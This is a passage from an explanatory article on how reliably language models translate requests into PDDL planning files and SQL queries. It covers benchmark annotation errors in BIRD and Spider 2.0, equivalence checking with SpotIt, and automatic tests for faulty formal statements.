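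A more important limit is that both problem files must share a domain file, which the check assumes is correct, so it can't detect errors in the actions, such as the missing capacity condition in the parcel example. Step 3 also needs separate code for each domain to run efficiently. Zuo and colleagues wrote this code for three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The check covers only basic PDDL, without durations or numbers.

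A parser accepted 96.1% of the problem files that GPT-4o wrote, and 94.4% led to a plan, but by this check only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after extra training on the task. Dantas and colleagues give these two figures as a range, but 24.8% was not the lowest result, since GPT-4o was among the best of the models without extra training.

Some of the gap has little to do with misunderstanding the request. Models often labeled objects with types, as many published PDDL files do, although two of the three domain files had no types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

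The results also date from 2024, and models have since become much better at planning. Corrêa and colleagues gave models correct PDDL files for 360 new tasks and asked for plans. GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. A strong model may therefore no longer need a planner to search for a plan. But a model's plan is not guaranteed to be valid, so the researchers had to check every plan with VAL. PDDL is still useful for checking plans, provided that the files describe the real task.

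### Automatic checks and repair

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested the checks that a user without a reference could run. GPT-4.1-mini received a correct domain file and wrote the problem file from a description. The system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that VAL approved and satisfied a language-model judge. Otherwise, the model received the complaints and had up to two more attempts. Afterwards, the researchers compared the final files with the references. These are the results with one worked example in the prompt:

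| Test problems | Accepted | Match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| AutoPlanBench, the same three kinds of domain | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| AutoPlanBench, three other domains | 48.3% | 65.0% |
| PDDL 2.1, which adds durations and numbers | 73.3% | 6.7% |

The checks made mistakes in both directions. In PDDL 2.1, two-thirds of the files passed the checks without matching the reference. Some of these files may still be faithful, because a match required the same objects and facts and exactly the same quantity to minimize or maximize. In the third row, 18.3% of all files matched the reference but failed the checks. Repair also lowered the share of matching files there, from 71.7% after the first attempt to 65.0% at the end.

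The judge probably caused many of these mistakes. The researchers read 24 outputs and agreed with it on only 13. It rejected 8 of the 17 files they considered faithful and accepted 3 of the 7 they considered unfaithful. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to trust this judge. Additional runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same general pattern of high acceptance and less reliable matches, especially in PDDL 2.1.

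Training a model can help more than repairing its output with feedback from a planner. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NL-PDDL-Bench, which contains about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains. Before training, only 9.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's parseable PDDL files led to a plan. Training on the benchmark raised this to 80.1%, and adding planner feedback raised it only to 80.7%. The same training made GPT-OSS-20B worse.

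Jiang and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a file that omits a road between two places. The truck can't move, the planner fails, and the model adds the road. A missing capacity condition wouldn't make the planner fail, so the model would get no such feedback. Every problem in the benchmark has a solution, so the tests can't show whether repair would turn an impossible task into a possible one.

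The paper measures meaning by whether a file gives a plan similar to the reference plan, and it reports that 81.2% of the trained Llama model's final files did. This figure can't be right under the paper's own definitions, because only about 69% of the files both parsed and led to a plan.

### Checking the plan instead of the files

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) judged translations by running their plans in a separate simulator with the correct rules. The model received a description and a list of action names, and had to write both the domain and problem files. A second model converted the resulting plan into commands for the simulator. The tests covered 106 problems in four domains, and all the methods below used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

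| Method | Invalid PDDL | No plan | Wrong plan | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translator | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| Planning directly, with written reasoning | – | – | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder solved 89.6% of the problems, twice as many as NL2Plan and more than the model solved by planning directly. Like a coding agent, it edits the files, runs a parser and a planner, and chooses what to fix next. It can also start a plan review, in which another model reads the plan and the original description but not the PDDL files.

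This review catches errors much like the one in the parcel example. In one domain, a robot sorts colored rings onto pegs, and the description doesn't say that a ring must be on top before the robot can lift it. Models often left out this condition, and the planner then moved rings from underneath others. The mistake is easier to notice in the plan than in the file, which doesn't show that a condition is missing. Without the review, PDDLCoder's success rate in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%, but in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle it did slightly better. The researchers ran each method only once.

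Faulty files can still produce a correct plan. If only one parcel needs delivering, the faulty parcel domain gives the right three steps, and the missing condition causes a problem only when someone reuses the file for two parcels. Laule and colleagues therefore don't claim that PDDLCoder's files are equivalent to the originals. Testing for equivalence is stricter than testing the plan, because any encoding that works for the task at hand passes the plan test.

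How serious the problem looks depends heavily on which of these tests is used. In Huang and Zhang's experiment with blocks and the most formal descriptions, GPT-4o's files led to a plan for 64 of 100 problems, and 60 of these plans were correct. In Planetarium, the same model's files nearly always led to a plan but were usually not equivalent to the reference. Differences in the descriptions and the required format explain part of this contrast, but many of the Planetarium files might have produced a usable plan.

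### The effect of the target language

A model that understands a task may still fail to express it in PDDL. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied tasks with steps that take time and can overlap, such as cooking a meal, where the goal was to find the schedule with the shortest total time. They compared PDDL 2.1 with a simpler format that lists the steps, how long each takes and which steps must come before others. CP-SAT, a program that solves problems stated as constraints, then finds the schedule from that list.

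On 600 tasks with 5 to 100 steps, GPT-5-mini averaged 20% with PDDL 2.1 and 86% with the constraint format. It reached 41% when it planned directly. Across four models, the average was 5% with PDDL and 94% with constraints.

The constraint format needs one line to say that step 2 comes before step 4. In PDDL, the model has to declare a fact such as "step 2 is done", make it an effect of step 2 and add it to the preconditions of step 4. Each extra part is another chance for a mistake. In a porridge recipe, GPT-5-mini made steps 1 and 3 wait for each other, so no plan existed. In a cake recipe, it made the final step, mixing and baking, wait for two steps that the text didn't mention as prerequisites. The planner still found a schedule, but the schedule took 62 minutes instead of 53.

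The low PDDL scores exaggerate the problem. By the study's count, PDDL files for tasks with 10 steps contained only about 12% of the required ordering constraints, yet the planner found the correct shortest time for about 72% of these tasks. That would be unlikely if nearly all the constraints were missing, so the scoring probably failed to recognize some valid ways of writing them. One example of an "incomplete" goal already requires all five steps to be done and omits only a second set of facts with the same meaning. Still, even when only the total time has to be right, GPT-5-mini scores 35% with PDDL, compared with 97% with constraints.

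A further experiment on 250 of the tasks separated understanding from writing. The model first listed the steps, times and ordering constraints, and an ordinary program converted the list into each formal language. The averages for the four models were:

| Who writes the formal text | Constraints | PDDL 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 83.4% | 0.1% |
| A program, from the model's list | 92.8% | 79.3% |
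| A program, from a correct list | 100% | 83.9% |

The models had evidently understood most of the tasks that they failed to write in PDDL. The last row also shows that the conversion program and the planner caused some failures by themselves, since they had a correct list to work from. (The paper's discussion gives somewhat lower PDDL figures than this table, but the pattern is the same.)

A person could also check the simpler list against the original instructions line by line. But the list suits these tasks particularly well because their instructions consist of steps, times and ordering constraints. The best target language depends on what the task requires it to express. On ten kitchen tasks that also required keeping track of a robot's position and what it was holding, the success rate was 0% with the constraint format and 17.5% with PDDL.

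Translating less at a time also helps. When the kitchen changed during a task, for example because a new order arrived, models that rewrote the whole constraint list succeeded 46.1% of the time. When they translated only the change and a program kept track of completed steps, success rose to 84.5%.

### Descriptions written from the answer

Most of these tests were built by writing English descriptions from existing PDDL, whereas a real user starts with a request in ordinary language. Planetarium, AutoPlanBench and NL-PDDL-Bench use templates to produce the descriptions. Laule and colleagues wrote their domain descriptions by hand but had a model produce most of the problem descriptions from PDDL files. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 write descriptions from PDDL and then checked them by hand.

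A description made this way usually contains every fact the file needs, often in similar words, so translating it back is partly copying. Huang and Zhang's most formal description of picking up a block lists "clear block, block on table, arm-empty" as the facts that must be true. Their natural version states only that the arm can move the top block and hold one block at a time, so the model must infer the rest. Scores fell as the descriptions became more natural. Scores on templated tests are therefore probably higher than models would get on requests that people write themselves.

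Even among generated descriptions, the wording seems to matter a great deal. In Rosa's study, GPT-4.1-mini, given no worked example in the prompt, produced files equivalent to the reference for 26.7% of the Planetarium problems and 84.2% of the AutoPlanBench problems from the same three kinds of domain. AutoPlanBench spells out each fact, while Planetarium often summarizes the situation and leaves the model to work out the individual facts. Differences in the domain files and problem size may also contribute to the gap.

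Generated text can also make a test unfairly hard. One Planetarium description says that "1 balls are distributed across the same number of grippers", which few people would write and some would struggle to interpret. In the study of overlapping steps, the researchers generated the ordering constraints at random and had Gemini 3 Flash invent activities to fit them. The reference schedule for the cake starts the mixing and baking after 8 minutes, when the oven still needs 7 minutes to heat up. GPT-5-mini wrongly added the conditions that the oven be hot and the pans greased, which weren't in the text but which a cook would probably have wanted.

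## Database questions translated into SQL

A faulty PDDL file sometimes leaves the planner with no plan, so the user knows that something went wrong. A faulty SQL query gives such a warning less often, because the database engine runs it and returns a wrong number that usually looks as plausible as the right one.

### Tables, joins and a wrong average

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row describes one item, such as an employee, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as a salary. Suppose a company has a table of employees:

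| id | name | salary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 40,000 |
| 2 | Ben | 80,000 |
| 3 | Cleo | 90,000 |

A second table, `assignments`, lists who works on what:

| employee_id | project |
|---|---|
| 1 | Website |
| 1 | Payroll |
| 1 | Audit |
| 2 | Website |

A query specifies which rows to combine, filter and summarize. A join combines rows from two tables when the rows share a value, so here it can pair each assignment with the right employee.

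Now a manager asks for the average salary of employees who work on a project. A text-to-SQL system gives a language model this question and the schema, a description of the database that lists its tables and columns and the links between them, often with some sample values. The model might write:

```sql
SELECT AVG(e.salary)
FROM employees AS e
JOIN assignments AS a ON a.employee_id = e.id;
```

The join produces four rows, three for Ana and one for Ben. Cleo drops out because she has no project. The engine then averages the four salaries: (40,000 + 40,000 + 40,000 + 80,000) / 4 = 50,000. But only two people work on projects, and their average salary is 60,000. The following query counts each of them once:

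```sql
SELECT AVG(salary)
FROM employees
WHERE id IN (SELECT employee_id FROM assignments);
```

The answer 50,000 looks plausible, but so does 70,000, which a query that ignored projects altogether would return. A tempting shortcut, `AVG(DISTINCT e.salary)`, counts each different salary value once and gives 60,000 here. If a fourth employee who also earned 40,000 joined a project, the shortcut would still return 60,000, but the right answer would be 53,333.

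Many systems add steps before and after the model writes the query. The system in *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first picks out the relevant tables and splits the question into parts. After writing a query, it checks it by back-translation, then runs it and tries to repair it if the engine reports an error or the result is empty, zero or missing. The salary query would pass this last step because it runs and returns an ordinary number, while a correct query whose answer is zero would trigger an unnecessary repair attempt.

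### Four sources of error

Most text-to-SQL research uses two families of benchmarks, BIRD and Spider. BIRD, described in *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, and many of the questions include a written hint about the subject. The original Spider, from 2018, has 10,181 questions on 200 databases. Its successor, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, has 632 harder problems based on company databases, which often have more than 1,000 columns. In all three, questions come with a reference query or its result.

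*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) audits the reference queries and sorts their errors into four types. Although people wrote these queries, the types describe a model's mistakes equally well.

In the first type, the query doesn't follow the logic of the question. Some BIRD questions ask for values strictly between two limits, but the reference query uses `BETWEEN`, which includes the limits. Four Spider 2.0 queries convert an end date to a time, which gives midnight at the start of that day, so they leave out almost all of the last day. Another Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The database's point function takes longitude first, but the annotators put latitude first. Both numbers are valid in either position, so the query runs without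 an error and searches for weather in northwestern Ukraine.

More often, the error comes from misunderstanding the columns or the data. The mistake in the salary query, for example, is visible only to someone who knows that an employee can appear in `assignments` more than once. In a BIRD database about student clubs, an event can have several budget rows, and some reference queries don't add them up. Another database has one table for the owners of posts and one for their editors, and six queries use the editors when the question is about the owners. Misleading documentation can also cause errors. One column separates schools from school districts, but the database's description marks it as not useful, so several queries about schools leave it out.

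A column's name can also lead a model to add an unnecessary calculation. Chen and colleagues' *GBV-SQL* paper gives a BIRD question about the school whose average writing score is 499. The table already has a column of average scores, but a model averaged them again for each charter number. If no two schools share a charter number, this gives the same answer for every school that has one, so a test could easily miss the error.

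The third type comes from missing knowledge of the subject. In Formula 1 results, "+1 Lap" means that a driver finished one lap behind the leader, but some queries treat these drivers as not having finished. Several medical queries calculate age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, so a person born in December 2000 is counted as 25 in January 2025. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. Its hint equates this range with K-12, and the query uses the K-12 enrollment column, which includes kindergarten. Since systems receive the hint with the question, a model has to follow this incorrect definition to match the reference query, although the two counts may well identify the same school.

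Finally, the question can be ambiguous. One question asks about a "doctor's diagnosis" in a database where two tables have a diagnosis column. Another asks who had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix, without specifying the year or whether to give the driver's name or number. Models can't reliably match the reference on such questions.

### The audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0

Jin and colleagues examined BIRD Mini-Dev, a set of 498 different questions that BIRD's makers chose from their larger development set (Dev), and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow with public reference queries. The audit had three stages:

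1. An AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 examined each question and its reference. It ran small test queries on the database, for up to 30 rounds, and wrote a report on any problem it found.
2. Two of the researchers independently checked every example that the agent had flagged. All four discussed the examples on which the two disagreed.
3. The researchers then searched the same databases for other examples of the errors they had confirmed. For Mini-Dev, they also included errors that the company Arcwise had reported in 2024.

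On Mini-Dev, the agent flagged 274 examples and the researchers confirmed 228. Arcwise's list added 23 that the agent had missed, and the manual search evidently added the last 12, for a total of 263 (52.8%). On Spider 2.0-Snow, they confirmed 70 of 79 flagged examples and found 6 more, for a total of 76 (62.8%). An example can have several types of error:

| Type of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
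|---|---|---|
| Logic of the question | 77 | 37 |
| Misread columns or data | 152 | 44 |
| Missing or wrong domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguity | 78 | 18 |
| Examples with at least one error | 263 | 76 |

These totals include ambiguous questions for which the reference query may be one reasonable answer, so they don't mean that more than half of the reference queries are wrong. Without the ambiguous examples, the rates would be 37% for Mini-Dev and 48% for Spider 2.0-Snow. These lower figures probably understate the share of wrong queries, since some ambiguous examples also have a wrong query. In seven of the ambiguous Spider examples, the only ambiguity Jin and colleagues describe is that the expected output leaves out quotation marks and the question doesn't mention this.

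The procedure could also miss errors, because the researchers focused mainly on examples the agent had flagged. Some verdicts also depend on judgment. In an earlier version of the audit, *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, Jin, Choi and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples (66.1%), four more than in the final count.

### How the corrections changed the rankings

To see how such errors affect a leaderboard, Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of the 1,534 questions in BIRD's Dev set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the SQL in 41 examples, the question in 19 and the hint in 17. In six cases they also added data to the database, because a wrong query happened to give the right result. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected questions.

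Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. The changes ranged from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 19, and systems moved by five places on average. Six of the systems moved as follows:

| System | Rank on the original questions | Rank on the corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
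| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%. It gained credit for 12 questions on which the researchers had corrected only the reference query. In five of these, the original reference had counted the same item more than once, much like the salary query. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake. It lost credit for two answers when the researchers fixed the references, and its overall score fell from 56% to 52%.

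Each of the 100 questions is worth a full percentage point, so a few answers can move a system several places. GSR fell nine places even though its score rose slightly. But the small sample can't easily explain the whole change in rankings. The systems ranked similarly on the 100 original questions and on the full Dev set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation between rankings on the original and corrected versions of those questions was only 0.32.

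Part of the change comes from the new wording of the questions. When the researchers corrected only the SQL and left the questions and hints as they were, the systems' ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with their ranking after all the corrections. The fully corrected test therefore grades the systems more fairly, but it also gives them clearer questions.

### Other estimates of the error rate

Earlier audits mostly gave lower figures. Arcwise's list covers 161 of the 498 Mini-Dev questions, or 32.3%. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL*, a 2024 study, gave the figure of 49% for BIRD's questions about finance. It also found that simple prompts beat more elaborate methods once the reference queries were correct.

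In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from BIRD's Dev set by hand and found errors in 68 (34%). They then built an automatic auditor that has four language models from different companies each write a query for a question. It compares the queries' results and structure with the reference, and checks for cues such as whether "how many" led to a count. It also learns which models are more reliable on which kinds of query. The auditor did better than a simple majority vote on 298 examples with hand-checked labels, and it estimated error rates of about 37% for the full BIRD set and 27% for the full original Spider set.

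The case for such a program is that several models are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each of four models were right 65% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all four would be wrong in about 1.5% of cases. But real models learn from similar data, so they may all misread a vague column name in the same way.

Zhou and colleagues also list results from two other projects, NL2SQL-BUGs and SQLDriller. *GBV-SQL* includes an audit of the original Spider. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes a 15-day review of BIRD's Dev set that corrected 412 examples, most often by changing only the SQL.

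| Audit | Questions | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | BIRD Dev | 6.9% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD Dev | 27% |
| Arcwise | BIRD Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | 200 from BIRD Dev | 34% |
| *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* | BIRD, finance | 49% |
| SQLDriller | BIRD Dev | 50.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| *GBV-SQL* | Spider Dev | 24% |
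| SQLDriller | Spider test set | 37.7% |
| Jin and colleagues | Spider 2.0-Snow, public references | 62.8% |

As with the mathematical collections, much of the spread probably reflects what each team counted as an error. NL2SQL-BUGs reported the lowest figure, using language models to look for a fixed list of errors, followed by a manual check. Several of the auditors also had an interest in the outcome. The *GBV-SQL* team, for example, had a reason to blame the reference queries when its own system failed. It found 245 faulty examples in Spider's Dev set, and 183 of them were among the roughly 210 questions that the system had failed. Excluding the faulty examples raised the system's score from 79.6% to 96.5%. Some of these faults are beyond dispute, such as stray spaces in the text of a flight database that make many of the reference queries fail.

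Even so, six of the seven BIRD audits found errors in more than a quarter of the examples, far more than the differences between leading systems. Zhou and colleagues estimate that two systems must be more than about 5 percentage points apart on the Dev set to tell with 95% confidence which is better. By this standard, the top system is not clearly better than any of the next 20.

### The makers' corrections

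BIRD's makers have corrected their data several times. In September 2023 they released a cleaner Dev set, fixing every error they had found, and GPT-4's score rose from 46.4% to 49.2%. They updated BIRD Mini-Dev in July 2025, so the 52.8% that Jin and colleagues reported for the first version doesn't apply to the current one.

The largest correction came on November 6, 2025. Five PhD researchers led a review of every example in the Dev set, with help from industry engineers. In its notes on the new version, the BIRD team thanks Arcwise and other users for reporting problems. The team also says that some ambiguity is part of natural language, and it plans a version of the test in which models can ask for clarification.

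After this review, Zhou and colleagues looked up the 68 errors from their sample in the new version and found 47 unchanged, which is nearly a quarter of the 200 questions. The BIRD reviewers may have missed these or not considered them errors.

Scores on the corrected set also suggest that something other than ability is limiting the models' scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, GPT-5.1 scored 64.0%, and Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, scored 63.2%. These models date from 2025, but one would expect such a narrow range if many references could be matched only by luck.

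BIRD reports that data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, which is hard to reconcile with the audits. If a third of the references are wrong, people who answer correctly should score much lower, unless most of the wrong references still return the right result. Perhaps the hidden test questions have far fewer errors than the Dev set, or the people who took the test had learned the annotators' habits. Zhou and colleagues think the test set may have similar errors to the Dev set, because systems rank similarly on both.

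Spider 2.0 has also changed. Jin and colleagues report that its makers updated the reference queries on October 29, 2025, two months after the date of the audited version. XLANG Lab also says it repaired its scoring program and recalculated the affected scores. Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope* points out that some of the databases are live, so when the data change, a correct query no longer returns the stored answer.

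### Why matching results can mislead

These benchmarks usually measure execution accuracy. A program runs the model's query and the reference query on the same test database and counts the model's query as correct if the results match. This is fairer than comparing the text of the queries, but it still accepts some wrong queries and rejects some correct ones, even when the reference query is correct.

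A wrong query passes if it happens to return the right answer on the test data. If every employee in the test database works on exactly one project, the faulty salary query gives the right average. The Grand Prix question had the same problem. Its database stores lap times as text, and "11:00" comes before "2:05" in alphabetical order, so a query that sorts the text will overlook any lap of ten minutes or more. The original data had no third lap that exposed this, so Jin and colleagues had to invent one. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Taming SQL Complexity*, add that queries with no matching rows all return the same empty table, which can let many wrong queries pass.

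Depending on the benchmark, a correct query may fail because its output differs from the reference in ways that don't matter to the user, such as an extra column or a different column order. BIRD's standard rule compares the results as sets of rows, ignoring row order and duplicates. This avoids some unfair failures, but it also accepts a ranking in the wrong order.

Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022), in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems*, examined a system's answers to Spider's Dev questions and found that execution accuracy wrongly accepted 4.4% of the queries and wrongly rejected 0.8%. They noticed wrong references in only 0.7% of the examples, far below later estimates of about a quarter. However, they called the 0.7% a minimum, and they were mainly studying the system's failures.

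### SpotIt and the search for a counterexample

Instead of relying on one test database, a program can look for a database on which two queries give different results. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, do this with an equivalence check that searches only small databases. For a chosen limit K, it tries to establish that

$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \quad \text{for every database } D \text{ with at most } K \text{ rows in each table,}$$

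where Q₁(D) and Q₂(D) are the results of the two queries. The check works as follows:

1. It starts with K = 1 and represents each possible value in the tables by an unknown.
2. It translates both queries into logical constraints on these unknowns and adds the condition that the two results differ.
3. It passes everything to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If there are none, the queries agree on every database of this size, and the check raises K by one.
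4. If the solver finds suitable values, they make up a small database. The check then runs both queries on it in a real database engine to confirm that the results differ.

One row is enough to distinguish a query that selects ids above 1 from one that selects ids above 2, since a table whose only id is 2 gives a result for the first and none for the second. The two salary queries need more data. With one or two assignments, they always agree, because either one person has all the assignments or two people have one each. At K = 3, Ana can have two projects and Ben one, so the faulty query returns 53,333 and the correct one returns 60,000. A person who sees this small database can tell immediately what is wrong.

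Klopfenstein and colleagues collected the answers of ten systems to the questions in BIRD's Dev set and applied the check, with K up to 5, to every answer that had passed the official test. They also tried each database that exposed one system's query on the other systems' queries. These are the results for the top five systems:

| System | Official test | After SpotIt | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
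| CSC-SQL, 32B model | 71.3% | 57.8% | 1 to 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% | 59.1% | 2 to 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% | 55.0% | 3 to 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% | 59.0% | 4 to 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B model | 69.2% | 58.0% | 5 to 3 |

According to the paper's introduction, accuracy drops by 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points, though the results table gives a slightly wider range of 10.2 to 14.3. Relative to the original scores, the drop is between 15% and 21%.

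The official test overstates these systems' accuracy by less than this drop, because most of the drop comes from errors in the reference queries. Klopfenstein and colleagues read 50 of the top system's queries that had passed the official test and failed SpotIt. The system was at fault in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was wrong in the rest, about 64%. If the sample is typical, only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points that the system lost came from its own mistakes. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test and then failed SpotIt, and the reference was wrong in 31 of these.

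One of these references is for a question about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. Normal results appear in the database as "-" or "+-". The reference excludes them with this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The query's condition reads like the English "not - or +-", but SQL treats "+-" as a separate condition, which is always false. The query therefore excludes only "-" and counts patients with "+-" as abnormal. On BIRD's test database, it still returns the same date of birth as a correct query.

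Klopfenstein and colleagues sometimes judge the reference queries too leniently. Another question asks how many male patients with a certain disease had tests in a given period and were not admitted to hospital. The reference query counts a patient once for every examination, the same mistake as in the salary example. The paper calls the question ambiguous because a hospital might want to measure its workload, but "how many male patients" means a number of people.

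### What SpotIt can't settle

No program can decide for every pair of SQL queries whether they always give the same result. SpotIt avoids this problem by limiting the size of the tables, so two queries that pass may still differ on a larger database. In an example from the 2022 study of Spider, the question asks for airlines with at least 10 flights, but the reference query selects those with more than 10. The two results differ only if an airline has exactly 10 flights, so a check with at most five rows per table (K = 5) would find no difference. Such cases may be rare. When Klopfenstein and colleagues raised K to 7 for one system, the search found few differences that it had not already found at K = 3.

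SpotIt also doesn't support every SQL feature. It could analyze at least 93% of the relevant pairs for each system on BIRD, but only 51% to 61% in an experiment with Spider 2.0. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.2% to 36.3% in that experiment, but the true number of differences could be much higher because pairs that SpotIt can't analyze still count as correct.

Some differences may never matter in practice. If the company allowed each employee only one project, the faulty salary query would always be right, but SpotIt would still report a difference unless the schema contained this rule. *Taming SQL Complexity* argues that business users often accept a query that gives the right result on realistic data. That is sensible for a single report but riskier for a query that people will keep using after the company changes its rules.

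SpotIt reexamines only queries that passed the official test, so it can lower a system's score but never raise it, even when a correct query failed because the reference was wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues counted 294 questions that the top system and at least eight of the other nine systems had failed. If wrong references caused most of these failures, even a perfect system could not score much above 80% on BIRD's Dev set.

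### Company databases

The highest published scores look much better than this. Zhou and colleagues mention systems above 80% on BIRD and above 90% on Spider 2.0. On XLANG Lab's leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, the best system scored 90.3% in May 2026. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the original Spider 2.0 tasks.

Some of this progress is surely real, but the 90.3% is weak evidence of how often the system would be right on new questions. In December 2024, XLANG Lab published the expected answers to all the examples so that developers could test their own systems. Anyone who tests repeatedly will end up adjusting the system to those answers, including the wrong ones.

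Results are far lower on private company data than on public benchmarks. *GROUND* (2026) describes the BEAVER benchmark as built from real private data warehouses. *NIFT-SQL* (2026) reports that the best AI agents reach 10.8% on it with GPT-5.2. Newer models would probably do better.

*NIFT-SQL* attributes the difficulty mainly to finding the right tables. A company may have hundreds or thousands of them, with names like `fclt_org_dlc_key` that mean nothing to an outsider. Finding tables can't be the whole difficulty, because accuracy rises only to 30.1% when the agents receive correct hints for every step labeled in BEAVER. Company questions also depend on rules that appear in no schema. According to *GROUND*, public benchmarks don't treat approved definitions of business figures, or filters that every report must apply, as separate requirements. *EntSQL* (2026) introduces a benchmark built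 around such private rules.

An accuracy of 10.8% doesn't show how the agent failed in the other cases. An agent that reports it can't find the right table does less harm than one that returns a wrong figure for last month's sales. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) therefore separately counts correct answers, refusals, and queries that ran but gave wrong answers. This requires a test with known answers because, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes, a user's new question comes without a reference query.

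## Automatic tests for a wrong translation

Users without a reference query, and people translating a new theorem or planning task, need another way to catch a wrong translation. Some automatic tests need only the formal text, while others also need the original wording, a reference translation or several independent translations.

| Test | Needs | Can find | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for a counterexample or a proof of the negation | Formal text | False statements | True statements that differ from the source |
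| Search for a contradiction | Formal text | Vacuous statements | All other errors |
| Equivalence check | Formal text, reference | Differences from the reference | Errors that the reference shares |
| Back-translation or language-model judge | Formal text, source | Any error, in principle | Errors that the model overlooks |
| Agreement among translations | Several translations | Errors in only some of them | Errors in all of them |

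### Tests that need only the formal text

The simplest test is to look for values that satisfy a statement's assumptions but not its conclusion. One problem in CombiBench, a collection of 100 combinatorics problems, is to show that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, they have only one midpoint, so the statement is false.

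Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that looks for counterexamples among small cases, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It misses any counterexample outside the range it tries. For instance, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n first fails at n = 40. A prover can go further by trying to prove the statement's negation, as the *Formal Conjectures* project does. A proof of the negation shows that the statement is false, but the statement may still be false if the prover doesn't find one.

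Another test is to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions. One FormalMATH problem is about a sequence in which the terms a_d, summed over all divisors d of n, equal 2ⁿ for every positive integer n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version also allows n = 0. In Mathlib, the set of divisors of 0 is empty, so for n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1, and the theorem is vacuously true.

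Contradictory assumptions are easier to find once a theorem has a finished proof. *Beyond LLM Judge* describes a check that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and compiles the same proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other. This check caught the vacuous theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, which all the language-model judges in the study had accepted. The source lists the zeros by absolute value, but the Lean version lists them by real part. No such list can exist, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues implies that no program can find every contradiction.

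Programs can also look for risky arithmetic. Another FormalMATH problem states that the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5 contains every number of the form a² + 1 and at least one more, where a and b are positive integers. This is true in ordinary arithmetic, since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, for which b² − 4b is 0 whenever b is 4 or less. The first set then starts 5, 10, 17 and lacks 2, which is of the form a² + 1. A checker can find this error by trying to prove that 4b is never more than b², and issuing a warning when it fails. Many warnings are harmless, because the checker also issues one when the subtraction is safe but it can't prove so.

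*Beyond LLM Judge* adds a numerical test that computes both sides of a formula at sample points. On ProofNet, the test flagged 85 statements, all of which *Ground False* had judged unfaithful. That number is surprisingly high for a collection with so much algebra and topology, where most statements have no numbers for a program to compute.

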